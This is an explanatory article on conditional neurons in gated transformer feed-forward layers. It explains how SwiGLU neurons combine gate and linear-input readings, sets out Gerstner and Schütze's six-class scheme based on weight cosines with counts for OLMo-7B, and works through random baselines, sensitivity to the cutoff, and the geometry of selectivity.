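# Conditional neurons in language models: how they arise and what they detect

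## How a gated neuron works and when it counts as conditional

A conditional neuron is a unit inside a language model that pushes the model's prediction in some direction only when a separate condition holds in the text. For example, it might strengthen the model's tendency to predict "review" next, but only where a verb is due. In most current open models, each neuron takes two measurements of its input and multiplies them, which makes conditional behaviour easy to build. Neurons in older models took only one measurement.

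Research on conditional neurons is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a model does from its internal arithmetic. Researchers in this field have studied single neurons for years, mostly by collecting the texts a neuron responds to or by inspecting what it adds to the prediction. They paid much less attention to the relation between a neuron's input and its output until Gerstner and Schütze (2025) sorted the neurons of 12 models by that relation in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. The technical sense of "conditional" comes from that paper.

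### The residual stream and the ungated neuron

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token at each position. Almost all language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with two parts each. The attention part moves information from earlier positions to the current one, and the feed-forward part (also called an MLP, for multilayer perceptron) then processes each position separately. For each position the model keeps a running vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and every part reads this vector and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the view of this vector as a shared channel, the residual stream. Because the parts only add to the stream, one layer's output stays there unless another component adds something that counteracts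 it.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The further the stream points along a token's vector, the higher that token scores as the next token.

A feed-forward layer consists of thousands of hidden units, called neurons. A neuron "reads" a direction by taking a dot product, which means the model multiplies the stream, entry by entry, with one of the neuron's weight vectors and sums the results. The sum is large and positive when the stream points along the weight vector, zero when the two are at right angles, and negative when the stream points the other way. The neuron "writes" by adding a multiple of another weight vector to the stream. Just before the reading, the model rescales the stream to a standard size, so the dot product depends on the stream's direction and hardly at all on its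 original length. In the formulas below, x is the rescaled stream.

An ungated neuron has one input weight w and one output weight d, and it adds to the stream

f(w · x) × d

where f is the activation function. The classic choice for f is ReLU, which passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. GELU, the choice in GPT-2, is a smoothed version of the same curve. A ReLU neuron therefore makes one test and has one response. It can add its output weight in larger or smaller amounts, and it can stay silent, but it can never subtract.

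Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, call the two sides of a neuron its reader and its writer, and point out that only a shared index links them. Shuffling the readers and writers together doesn't change what the layer computes, but shuffling only the writers can, even though every statistic of the readers alone or the writers alone stays the same. A method that inspects only one side therefore cannot detect how readers and writers are paired, and whether a neuron is conditional depends on that pairing.

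### The gated neuron

A gated neuron has three weight vectors. Two of them read from the stream: the gate weight g and the linear input weight u. The output weight d is what the neuron writes. At each token the neuron adds

SiLU(g · x) × (u · x) × d

to the stream. SiLU, also called Swish, is the function t × sigmoid(t), where the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−t)) climbs smoothly from 0 to 1. For large positive t, SiLU(t) is close to t itself; for very negative t it is close to zero. The gate is open at a token when the gate reading g · x is positive, and closed when it is zero or negative. The linear input reading passes through no curve at all, hence its name.

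A layer of such neurons is a SwiGLU layer. A GeGLU layer has the same form but uses GELU instead of SiLU, where GELU(t) is t times the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Many papers and code libraries call the matrix of linear input weights the "up" projection and the matrix of output weights the "down" projection.

Dauphin and colleagues introduced gated linear units in convolutional language models, using a sigmoid as the gate. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) used them in the feed-forward layers of transformers and compared several gate functions. He trained one model of each kind to fill in missing stretches of text. A gated layer needs three weight matrices and an ungated layer needs two, so he cut the gated layers from 3,072 neurons to 2,048 to keep the parameter count equal. After 524,288 training steps, the log-perplexity on held-out text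 (average surprise per token; lower is better) was 1.677 with ReLU and 1.679 with GELU, compared with 1.636 with SwiGLU and 1.633 with GeGLU. These are single runs, but repeats of a shorter training run differed by only about 0.003 to 0.010.

One of Shazeer's variants had no activation function and simply multiplied the two readings. It reached 1.648, about two thirds of the way from ReLU to GeGLU, so most of the benefit seems to come from the multiplication rather than the gate's activation function. Shazeer offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the reasons for the success of gated layers as poorly understood.

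Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Prox* that gated layers have largely replaced ReLU and GELU layers, and that SwiGLU, used in Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral, is the most widely adopted kind. Google's Gemma family uses GeGLU, as *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) notes for Gemma 2. Some mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many small feed-forward networks, also use gated layers. One of them, OLMoE, which Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) include in *Closed Gates Leak*, has 64 SwiGLU networks per layer and uses eight for each token. Much of the older research on neurons used GPT-2, Pythia and OPT, which have no gates, so its findings may not carry over to gated models.

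### Four combinations of sign

A neuron in a two-dimensional stream is enough to show how the product behaves. Let the gate weight be (1, 0), the linear input weight (0, 1) and the output weight (0, 1). The gate then reads the first coordinate of x, the linear input reads the second, and the neuron writes along the second. Leaving the rescaling of the stream aside, five inputs give these results:

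| Input x | Gate reading | Linear input reading | Added along the second axis (SiLU) | The same with GELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2, open | 1 | 1.76 | 1.95 |
| (2, −1) | 2, open | −1 | −1.76 | −1.95 |
| (−1, 1) | −1, closed | 1 | −0.27 | −0.16 |
| (−1, −1) | −1, closed | −1 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| (−4, 1) | −4, closed | 1 | −0.07 | −0.0001 |

When the gate is open, the neuron adds its output weight if the linear input reading is positive and subtracts it just as strongly if the reading is negative. An ungated neuron does not do this. Anyone who looks only at a gated neuron's largest positive activations will miss half of its strong responses.

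With SiLU or GELU, a closed gate still lets a small amount through with the sign reversed, because both functions are slightly negative for every negative gate reading. Dam and Gopalakrishnan give the lowest values as −0.278 for SiLU and −0.170 for GELU. SiLU reaches its lowest point at a reading of about −1.28 and GELU at about −0.75, and both curves climb back towards zero as the reading becomes more negative. That is why the input (−4, 1) has less effect than (−1, 1), although its gate reading is far more negative. With ReLU as the gate function, the last three rows of the table would all be zero. The section on closed gates discusses how much these small reversed amounts matter in a real model.

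The gate sets a multiplier for the linear input, which is the second coordinate. If the gate reading is fixed at 2 in the first coordinate, the neuron adds 1.76 times the second coordinate. At −1 the factor is −0.27, and at −4 it is −0.07.

It follows that a gated neuron has no fixed input direction of the kind an ungated neuron has. Its sensitivity to small changes in x is the vector

SiLU(g · x) × u + SiLU′(g · x) × (u · x) × g

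where SiLU′ is the slope of the curve. At the input (2, 1) this comes to about (1.09, 1.76), and at (2, −1) to (−1.09, 1.76): the same neuron, with its response to the first coordinate reversed. Oh and colleagues warn on these grounds that the weights of a gated neuron and its behaviour on real inputs may point to different conclusions. The part of its sensitivity that lies along u carries the gate value as a factor, and that value is negative on average for a neuron whose gate is mostly closed.

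In trained models, the four combinations occur at very different rates. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) ran OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens of text and counted how often each combination of signs occurred for each neuron. For neuron 31.9634 (unit 9634 in layer 31, the last), the gate was open and the linear input negative on 67.7% of tokens, while the gate was closed and the linear input negative on 17.34%. The two combinations with a positive linear input made up the remaining 15% or so. The GLUScope tool stores text examples separately for each combination, because the small activations behind a closed gate would never appear in a list of the strongest activations overall.

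### The sign symmetry

Flipping the signs of both the linear input weight and the output weight doesn't change the neuron's effect on the stream, because the two minus signs cancel for every input. In the worked example, both weights become (0, −1). The input (2, 1) now gives a linear input reading of −1 and an activation of −1.76. Multiplying that activation by the output weight again adds 1.76 to the stream along the second axis.

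The sign of the gate weight can't be flipped in the same way, because SiLU treats positive and negative readings differently. With a gate weight of (−1, 0), the input (2, 1) would close the gate, and the neuron would add −0.24 instead of 1.76.

Neuron 31.9634 shows how this symmetry matters in practice. Gerstner and Schütze described this neuron in 2025 with an output weight that points away from the token "again", and noted that it often activates positively. In *GLUScope*, the same neuron's output weight points towards "again", and most of its activations are negative. The two descriptions are equivalent because the signs of both the output weight and the activations are flipped. The sign of an activation therefore has meaning only relative to the direction of the output weight. Whether the linear input weight and the output weight agree or oppose each other is a real property of a neuron,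 since flipping both preserves their relation. The sign of the relation between the gate weight and the output weight, on its own, depends only on the choice of sign convention.

### What a direction can stand for

Cosine similarity is the standard measure for comparing the directions of two weight vectors. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In the worked example, the linear input and output weights have a cosine similarity of 1, and the gate weight has a cosine similarity of 0 with both.

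To interpret a neuron, researchers usually suppose that directions in the stream correspond to concepts. A token's unembedding vector is the easiest case, because a neuron that writes along it directly raises that token's score. The correspondence is rarely clean, because models appear to use superposition, representing more features than the stream has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) developed the idea in small artificial networks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still treats it as a hypothesis. Superposition causes interference, since a neuron that reads one feature also picks up a little of others whose directions overlap with it. The interference is tolerable as long as few features are present at once.

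A related problem is the polysemantic neuron, which responds to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a single neuron for city names, date formats and programming-language tokens. Such a neuron has definite weights and cosines, but it can't be labeled with a single concept.

### Two senses of "conditional"

In the narrow sense, a conditional neuron is a gated neuron that writes along or against its linear input direction while its gate weight points in a different direction. Gerstner and Schütze give an example in which the linear input and output weights both lie along the direction for "review" as the next token, and the gate weight lies along a direction for "a verb comes next". If a verb is due, the neuron strengthens the stream's existing leaning towards or away from "review", which they call conditional enrichment. If there is no evidence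 for or against a verb, the gate reading is near zero and the neuron does almost nothing. With the output weight reversed, the neuron counteracts the existing leaning, which is conditional depletion. Both belong to a scheme of six classes based on the angles between the weights.

The neuron in the worked example is a pure conditional enrichment neuron. If all three of its weight vectors were (0, 1) instead, the gate and linear input would both equal the same number t, and the neuron would add t² × sigmoid(t) along the second axis. The first coordinate would have no effect, so the neuron would still be gated but would have no separate condition.

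Whether a neuron is conditional in the narrow sense depends only on geometry, not on what its gate detects. In some neurons, the gate and the linear input detect much the same concept using two different directions.

In the broad sense, a conditional neuron is any neuron whose response to a token depends on the surrounding context, such as one that is active mainly in French text. Such a neuron doesn't need a gate, because attention has already added information about earlier tokens to the residual stream before the neuron receives its input. Models without gates, such as GPT-2 and Pythia, can therefore contain conditional neurons too. Taken literally, this definition would cover a very large share of all neurons, so it is useful mainly when context changes the response a lot.

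The sections on weight angles, selectivity, finding out what a neuron detects, and closed gates use the narrow sense. The section on neurons that respond to language or topic uses the broad sense. The sections on training and on the model's predictions use both, because their experiments cover gated and ungated models.

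## Classifying neurons by the angles between their weights

Whether a neuron is conditional in the narrow sense depends only on the angles between its weights, so anyone who has the weights can check without running the model. Gerstner and Schütze did this for every neuron in 12 models. Computing the angles took less than a minute per model on a single graphics card, while finding the texts that activate each neuron most strongly took about 25 hours for just one of those models.

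### Three cosines, six classes

An ungated neuron has only one angle to measure, between its input and output weights. If the cosine of that angle is near 1, the neuron adds more of the direction it reads. If the cosine is near −1, it removes that direction, and if it is near 0, the neuron writes a direction unrelated to the one it reads.

A gated neuron has two reading directions and therefore three angles. The procedure has four steps:

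1. Compute the cosine between the linear input weight u and the output weight d. Its sign matters, because it separates neurons that add what they read from neurons that remove it.
2. Compute the cosine between the gate weight g and the output weight d, and drop the sign, which depends only on the sign convention.
3. Count a cosine as clearly different from zero if it is above 0.5 or below −0.5, and as roughly zero otherwise. The two results together determine the class.
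4. Compute the cosine between g and u, again without the sign, and mark the neuron as atypical if this third cosine doesn't fit the other two.

The first cosine has three possible results and the second has two, which gives six classes. The last column of the table describes the neuron while its gate is open. It uses the example from the previous section, with one direction for "review" as the next token and another for "a verb comes next".

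| Class | Cosine of u and d | Cosine of g and d, sign dropped | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | All three weights lie along "review". The neuron strengthens a leaning towards "review". |
| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | up to 0.5 | u and d lie along "review", g along "verb". If a verb is due, the neuron strengthens the existing leaning towards or away from "review". |
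| Depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | g and u lie along "review", d points the opposite way. The neuron weakens a leaning towards "review". |
| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | up to 0.5 | u lies along "review", d points the opposite way, g lies along "verb". If a verb is due, the neuron counteracts the existing leaning. |
| Proportional change | between −0.5 and 0.5 | above 0.5 | g and d lie along "review", u along "verb". If the stream leans towards "review", the neuron adds to that leaning when a verb is due and subtracts from it when the evidence is against a verb. |
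| Orthogonal output | between −0.5 and 0.5 | up to 0.5 | g lies along "verb", u along "review", and d along some third direction. |

Gerstner and Schütze call the first five classes input manipulators, because these neurons write along or against a direction that they also read.

Conditional enrichment and proportional change use the same two concepts in swapped roles, which matters because only the linear input can be strongly negative and still produce a strong response. A conditional enrichment neuron can therefore act whether the stream leans towards "review" or away from it. A proportional change neuron responds strongly only when the stream leans towards "review", but it can push the prediction either way.

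### Atypical neurons and the limit on the cosines

The third cosine often follows from the other two. For example, if g and u are both nearly parallel to d, they must be nearly parallel to each other. But most real neurons have intermediate angles, so two of the cosines constrain the third less tightly.

Suppose g and u are at right angles, and scale all three vectors to length 1. The output weight then splits into a part along the gate weight, a part along the linear input weight, and a remainder r at right angles to both:

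d = a × g + b × u + r

Taking the dot product of both sides with g shows that a is the cosine between gate and output. The dot product with u shows in the same way that b is the cosine between linear input and output. The three parts are at right angles to one another, so Pythagoras' theorem gives

1 = a² + b² + |r|²

and therefore a² + b² ≤ 1. The sum reaches 1 only if there is no remainder, which means that the output weight lies in the plane of the two reading weights.

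When the two reading directions are orthogonal, a must be 0 if b is 1, so a neuron that writes exactly along its linear input is a conditional enrichment neuron. Both cosines can still exceed 0.5, because the squares of two cosines of 0.5 add up to only half the limit. For example, an output weight halfway between g and u has a cosine of about 0.71 with each. By these two cosines the neuron is an enrichment neuron, but it reads two separate directions instead of one. Gerstner and Schütze call this atypical enrichment.

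Depletion neurons, too, are atypical when gate and linear input are not aligned. Neurons in the two conditional classes and the proportional change class are atypical when gate and linear input are aligned. Orthogonal output has no atypical variant.

### Two neurons in OLMo-7B

Neuron 28.4737 is an enrichment neuron. The cosine similarity is 0.71 between its linear input and output weights, 0.50 between its gate and output weights, and 0.53 between its gate and linear input weights. All three weight vectors point towards "review" and similar tokens. In 20 million tokens of text, the neuron's largest positive activation was 13.75, on the line break after an e-book's description, before the text continues with "Reviews". Its largest negative activation was −2.25. The neuron appears to reinforce a prediction that the model has already partly made.

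Neuron 30.10972 is a proportional change neuron, with a cosine of 0.58 between its gate and output weights. Both weights point away from the token "when", so the gate opens where the residual stream also points away from "when". The linear input weight points towards "when" and away from words such as "timing" and "dates". If the stream contains such time-related predictions, the linear input reading is negative. The neuron then adds a negative multiple of its output weight, which raises the score of "when". If time-related predictions are absent too, the reading is positive and the neuron lowers the score of "when" further.

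The neuron's strongest negative activation, −6.14, was on the word "at" in a clumsy sentence about webpages, just before "as soon as". Gerstner and Schütze suspect that a program had paraphrased "at once" word by word, since "as soon as" and "when" can both replace "once" in other contexts. They found another copy of the text that reads "at when", and OLMo-7B's training data may have included such copies.

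Gerstner and Schütze chose these neurons only from those whose output weight singles out a small set of tokens, and for most classes they took the one that does so most sharply. Such neurons are mostly in the last few layers. Gerstner and Schütze concede that this choice could be seen as cherry-picking and that less interpretable neurons, or neurons in earlier layers, may behave differently.

### How common each class is

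For OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze published the full counts. The shares in the table follow from those counts.

| Class | Neurons | Share | Of these, atypical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | 260 | 0.07% | 236 |
| Conditional enrichment | 122,347 | 34.7% | 674 |
| Depletion | 847 | 0.24% | 604 |
| Conditional depletion | 12,483 | 3.5% | 44 |
| Proportional change | 23,942 | 6.8% | 128 |
| Orthogonal output | 192,377 | 54.6% | – |

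About 45% of the neurons write along or against a direction they read, and roughly three quarters of those are conditional enrichment neurons. Neurons with all three weights on one line are very rare. Only 24 of the 352,256 neurons are typical enrichment neurons, including the "review" neuron, 28.4737.

In Llama-3.2-3B, which Gerstner and Schütze treat as representative of the 12 models, input manipulators make up 25% of all neurons and about half of those in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of input manipulators are conditional enrichment neurons, which therefore make up at least a fifth of the model's neurons.

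The models other than Llama-2-7B are Mistral-7B, Yi-6B, two OLMo models, two Qwen2.5 models, and four models from the Llama and Gemma families. They have from half a billion to nine billion parameters. In all of them, conditional enrichment dominates the early-middle layers. The median cosine between linear input and output is positive in the early layers and negative at the end.

This late shift towards depletion is mostly weak. A negative median means that more than half of a layer's neurons write at least slightly against their linear input, but far fewer pass the −0.5 mark. In Llama-3.2-3B, input manipulators are relatively rare in the late layers, and many of them are proportional change neurons. The last three layers also contain a small, separate group of neurons that are close to pure depletion and write strongly against what they read.

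The first layer differs a lot between models. In layer 0 of Yi-6B, 68% of the neurons are conditional enrichment neurons. They almost disappear in the layers that follow, then make up about 25% of the neurons in each of layers 11 to 17 (of 32). The OLMo models also have many conditional enrichment neurons from the first layer onwards and, unusually, many conditional depletion neurons in later layers. This is clearest in OLMo-1B, where 1,418 of the 8,192 neurons (17%) in layer 9 of 16 are conditional depletion neurons.

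Gerstner and Schütze suggest that conditional enrichment neurons in early layers add related information to concepts, perhaps as a step in recalling facts, and that depletion neurons in later layers remove information that the next-token prediction doesn't need. They had not tested this by ablation when they proposed it. The counts are compatible with the idea, but weight angles alone cannot establish a neuron's function.

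The scheme has the clear advantage of giving every neuron a class. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) had defined roles mostly by the output weight. For example, prediction neurons raise the scores of a coherent set of tokens, and partition neurons raise one set and lower another. When Gerstner and Schütze applied these roles to OLMo-7B with strict thresholds, only 2,735 neurons received one, less than 1% of the model's neurons. The two schemes overlap in the depletion class, where 124 of the 243 typical neurons are also prediction or partition neurons. So about half of the neurons that most clearly remove what they read also have a sharply defined effect on particular tokens.

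### The opposite pattern in GPT-2 and OPT

Older models without gates show depletion in early layers instead of late ones. Gurnee and colleagues compared how often a neuron is active with the cosine between its input and output weights, in two sizes of GPT-2 and in Pythia-160M. Almost all very frequently active neurons had input and output weights in nearly opposite directions, and these neurons were mostly in the first quarter of the layers. They listed this result among their paper's "mysteries" and offered no explanation.

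Gerstner and Schütze also cite Voita and colleagues, who found that some neurons in the early layers of OPT, a ReLU model, detect a specific token and then suppress it. Voita and colleagues identified these neurons by their activations, not their weights, so the neurons may or may not count as depletion neurons by angle.

The strength of the pattern varies by model. Dam and Gopalakrishnan report median cosines between input and output weights of −0.36 for Pythia-160M, −0.096 for GPT-2 and −0.102 for GPT-2 medium. The typical neuron in Pythia therefore writes noticeably against the direction it reads. In GPT-2 this opposition is slight, and the most notable cases are the frequently active early neurons.

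It is unclear whether the gate causes the difference. Gerstner and Schütze conclude that gated models have a quite different internal structure, but the two groups of models also differ in size, training data and age. Nobody in this line of work has trained a gated and an ungated model on the same data and then compared the angles layer by layer.

GPT-2 and the gated models do share two features. The input-output cosine rarely goes beyond about 0.8 in either direction. Also, Gerstner and Schütze report in the *GLUScope* paper that OLMo-7B neurons whose gate is open more often tend to have a lower cosine between linear input and output. Gurnee and colleagues saw a similar pattern in GPT-2, with positive activation in place of an open gate.

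### What chance would give

The counts mean little unless we know what counts random weights would produce. The May 2025 version of Gerstner and Schütze's paper doesn't give this baseline, but we can make a first estimate with simple geometry.

The cosine between two random directions in a space with n dimensions has a typical size of 1/√n. If we rotate the space so that one direction lies along the first coordinate axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of that vector's n coordinates add up to 1, so each square is 1/n on average. Llama-3.2-3B's residual stream has 3,072 dimensions, so the typical size is about 0.018. A cosine of 0.5 is about 28 times as large, and the probability that two random directions reach it is below one in 10^160.

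In a model with random weights, then, practically every neuron would be an orthogonal output neuron. If training aligned the linear input and output weights of some neurons but left all the gates random, those neurons would become conditional enrichment or conditional depletion neurons, because their gates would still be nearly orthogonal to both of the other weight vectors.

The "enrichment" part of the label "conditional enrichment" is therefore much stronger evidence of an effect of training than the "conditional" part. Enrichment requires a cosine that chance essentially never produces, so it must come from training. A neuron counts as conditional if its gate is not aligned with its output, which is also what we would expect by chance. When more than 80% of a model's input manipulators are conditional enrichment neurons, we can conclude that training aligns many linear inputs with their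 outputs and seldom aligns the gates as well, but not that it made each gate a meaningful condition.

Gerstner and Schütze offer a different reason why the gate and linear input are so often orthogonal. They suggest that reading from two different directions lets a neuron detect a concept more precisely, which they call double checking. This may be true, but the two would also be orthogonal if the second direction had no benefit. An orthogonal gate can still respond to something very specific. Since the angle is the same whether or not there is a benefit, deciding between these explanations requires finding out what the gate detects.

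The estimate of 0.018 assumes that weight vectors spread evenly over all dimensions. Real weight vectors may be concentrated in fewer dimensions, which would raise the cosines between unrelated vectors. But the effect would have to be extreme to explain the data. If all the weights lay in only 100 dimensions, chance cosines would still be around 0.1. They would typically be 0.5 only if the weights lay in about four dimensions.

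A better baseline would pair each neuron's trained linear input weight with the trained output weight of another neuron in the same layer, and count how many of these mismatched pairs pass 0.5. This would keep any crowding and remove only the pairing, which, as Oh and colleagues point out, no statistic of the input weights alone or the output weights alone can reveal.

*Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) compares the input weights of neurons with the output vectors of components in earlier layers. Most of the dot products are close to zero. This suggests that input and output weights from different places in a model usually aren't aligned, although dot products also depend on the lengths of the vectors, so they can't be compared directly with 0.5. In every gated model that Dam and Gopalakrishnan followed through training, the alignment of input and output weights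 increased, as one would expect if it is learned.

### How much depends on the 0.5 cutoff

Gerstner and Schütze call 0.5 a "relatively permissive" cutoff and chose it because they expected it to give an informative classification. They say the line between conditional and unconditional classes is somewhat arbitrary. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, at which only a quarter of the output weight's squared length lies along the linear input weight.

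Even an enrichment neuron usually adds something besides what it reads. Gerstner and Schütze give the example of a neuron that reads "Ireland" and writes "Dublin". The directions for two related concepts can overlap, and a neuron that reads one and writes the other would then have the angles of a partial enrichment neuron.

Many cosines on the "roughly zero" side of the cutoff are far from zero. OLMo-7B has 4,096 dimensions, so cosines between random vectors would have a standard deviation of about 0.016. Gerstner and Schütze list all three cosines for six example neurons, one from each class. Only one of these 18 values (−0.027) is within two standard deviations of zero. The example neuron for the orthogonal output class has a cosine of −0.41 between gate and output, about 26 standard deviations from zero.

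The listed cosines also make it possible to work out which class each of the six would have had with a slightly different cutoff.

| Neuron | g and u | g and d | u and d | Class at 0.4 | Class at 0.5 | Class at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28.4737 | 0.529 | 0.505 | 0.706 | enrichment | enrichment | conditional enrichment |
| 28.9766 | 0.476 | 0.412 | 0.598 | enrichment | conditional enrichment | orthogonal output |
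| 31.9634 | −0.716 | 0.722 | −0.854 | depletion | depletion | depletion |
| 29.10900 | 0.499 | −0.499 | −0.578 | depletion | conditional depletion | orthogonal output |
| 30.10972 | −0.454 | 0.581 | −0.418 | depletion | proportional change | orthogonal output |
| 29.4180 | −0.027 | −0.406 | 0.067 | proportional change | orthogonal output | orthogonal output |

Four of the six neurons change class if the cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and four change if it rises to 0.6. Only neuron 31.9634, the "again" neuron from the previous section, keeps its class in both cases. Neuron 29.10900 counts as conditional only because its gate-output cosine is 0.4992, just below the cutoff of 0.5. A single neuron's label can therefore depend on the exact cutoff, but these six neurons were hand-picked from the last layers, so they can't show how many of a model's neurons are this close to a boundary.

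Gerstner and Schütze plotted every neuron by its cosines and found no dense group with both output cosines near zero, as one would expect if orthogonal output were a natural category. Many orthogonal output neurons belonged to the same large cloud as the conditional enrichment neurons, centred clearly above zero on the linear input-output cosine. The cutoff between the two classes runs through the middle of this cloud, so the figure of 25% for Llama-3.2-3B would rise with a lower cutoff and fall with a higher one, almost to zero at 0.8.

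Dam and Gopalakrishnan classify neurons by sign alone, without the 0.5 cutoff. They call a neuron strengthening if its output weight is even slightly aligned with its linear input weight, and weakening otherwise. In the middle layers of ten gated models, between 53% and 91% of neurons are strengthening, depending on the model. Random weights would give about 50% by this measure, compared with almost none under the 0.5 cutoff, so a model at 53% is only slightly above chance.

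Many models multiply each coordinate of the rescaled stream by a learned factor, the gain, before it reaches the neurons. Dam and Gopalakrishnan also differ from Gerstner and Schütze in including the gain when they determine the sign, because it affects what the neuron responds to. The choice makes no difference for OLMo models, which have no such factors, but in other models it can change the classification of a neuron near the boundary. For example, if the linear input weight is (1, 1) and the output weight is (1, −0.5), their dot product is 0.5, so they are on the same side. With a gain of 1 on the first coordinate and 3 on the second, the weighted sum becomes 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the neuron counts as weakening.

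Comparisons between layers depend much less on these choices than the counts do. The median cosine needs no cutoff, and it falls from positive to negative as depth increases in all 12 models.

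## Why two reading directions make a neuron more selective

Gerstner and Schütze base double checking on the fact that two orthogonal vectors can both have positive cosine similarity with a third. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, but each has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with (1, 1). If (1, 1) is the direction for "well" as the next token, a neuron whose reading weights are (1, 0) for the gate and (0, 1) for the linear input tests for "well" twice.

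Two orthogonal weights can't both have a cosine above 0.71 with the same direction, because the squares of the two cosines add up to at most 1. But in a model with thousands of dimensions, much smaller cosines are meaningful. In OLMo-7B, a cosine of 0.2 with a concept's direction is about 13 times the typical size for random vectors. If the gate and the linear input both have this cosine, the shared part adds only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to the cosine between them. Two weights can therefore detect the same concept while being nearly orthogonal to each other.

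### From a half-space to a quadrant

If the gate weight and the linear input weight are both (1, 0), both readings equal the first coordinate, so both are positive in the half of the plane where that coordinate is positive. If we change the linear input weight to (0, 1), both readings are positive only in the quadrant where both coordinates are positive. This change shrinks the region in which the neuron strongly adds its output weight from half of the plane to a quarter.

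For other angles, let θ be the angle between the gate weight and the linear input weight. The readings depend only on the part of the input that lies in the plane of these two vectors. Each reading is positive on half of that plane, a sector of 180 degrees, and one sector is rotated by θ against the other. They overlap in a sector of 180° − θ. If the inputs are spread evenly over all directions, the share with two positive readings is, with θ in radians,

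(π − θ) / 2π

| Angle θ | Both readings positive | Gate open, linear input negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 50% | 0% |
| 60° | 33% | 17% |
| 90° | 25% | 25% |
| 120° | 17% | 33% |

The two shares in each row add up to 50% because the gate is open for half of the inputs at every angle. Increasing the angle between the gate and linear input directions therefore makes the neuron subtract its output weight in some cases where it would otherwise have added it, but doesn't change how often the neuron is inactive.

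Subtraction can be useful in itself. In neuron 25.8607 of OLMo-7B, all three weights correspond to city-related tokens, although the linear input has a low cosine with the other two. The neuron activates on "Paris", which, as Gerstner and Schütze point out, sometimes means the French government. When the gate responds but the linear input doesn't indicate that the text is about a city, the neuron promotes related meanings such as national governments.

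The table also depends on a choice of sign. The rows for 60° and 120° describe the same neuron with adding and subtracting swapped, because of the sign symmetry. The 17% share therefore describes the selectivity of only one of the neuron's two strong responses, and the other is correspondingly less selective.

### Why real text need not follow the formula

If inputs were evenly spread, every gate would be open on half of all tokens, but in the ten gated models that Dam and Gopalakrishnan examined, between 62% and 83% of gates were closed at a token, depending on the model. Both readings can be positive only when the gate is open, so the average share of tokens on which both are positive is at most 17% to 38% in these models, whatever the angles between the reading directions.

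Each layer adds a component to the residual stream that is the same at every token, and a few coordinates are much larger than the rest at every token. Dam and Gopalakrishnan removed both before comparing the outputs of neighbouring layers, and in two models the sign of the result depended on whether they had subtracted the shared component. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) reports that a few dimensions dominate cosine similarities in older transformers. When single dimensions were set to zero, the ones that dominated the cosines did not dominate the model's behaviour in the same way. A dimension can therefore have a large effect on the geometry without being equally important for predictions.

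A shared component shifts a neuron's readings at all tokens. For example, if it points along g − u, it raises the gate reading and lowers the linear input reading, so an open gate with a negative linear input becomes the usual case.

Neuron 31.9634, the "again" neuron, has this pattern. With the signs used in the GLUScope tool, its gate and linear input weights have a cosine of 0.72, which is an angle of 44°. The formula gives 38% for two positive readings, 38% for two negative ones and 12% for each mixed combination. Gerstner and Schütze also expected the two readings to have the same sign most of the time. But the gate is open and the linear input negative in 67.7% of cases, more than five times the predicted share. A shared component could explain this, but the counts alone aren't enough to confirm it.

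### The neuron as a quadratic form

Leaving out the SiLU function gives a second way to see what the two readings do. The activation is then (g · x) × (u · x). Layers of such neurons, including Shazeer's variant without an activation function, are called bilinear. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) confirmed in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* that these layers perform almost as well as SwiGLU, with equal loss for the same training time and slightly higher loss for the same amount of data.

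The product is a quadratic form, which means that it is a weighted sum of products of pairs of coordinates. The weights form the matrix guᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th entry of g times the j-th entry of u. Every square matrix is the sum of a symmetric and an antisymmetric part, and the antisymmetric part contributes nothing when the same x stands on both sides. Only the symmetric part counts:

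(guᵀ + ugᵀ) / 2

Swapping g and u doesn't change this matrix, so a bilinear neuron has no real distinction between gate and linear input.

A symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, which it only stretches, shrinks or reverses. The factor for each direction is its eigenvalue. If g and u have length 1, multiplying the matrix by g + u gives (cos θ + 1)/2 times g + u, and multiplying it by g − u gives (cos θ − 1)/2 times g − u. All directions perpendicular to both weights have an eigenvalue of zero. The activation is therefore

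(g · x)(u · x) = (cos θ + 1)/2 × s² + (cos θ − 1)/2 × m²

where s is the reading of x along the sum g + u, scaled to length 1, and m is the reading along the difference g − u, scaled in the same way.

When the angle between the two weights is 0°, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0, so the neuron squares one reading. At 60° they are 0.75 and −0.25, at 90° they are 0.5 and −0.5, and at 120° they are 0.25 and −0.75. An orthogonal pair therefore responds positively to the sum of its two weights and equally strongly, but negatively, to their difference. With the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), the input (1, 1) gives 1 and the input (1, −1) gives −1. If the sum is the direction of a concept, the negative response to the difference suppresses the neuron's output on inputs that match one weight much better than the other.

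The formula also shows that a narrower region comes with a weaker response. At 120°, both readings are positive for only 17% of evenly spread inputs, but the response along the sum of the two directions is a quarter of what it is at 0°.

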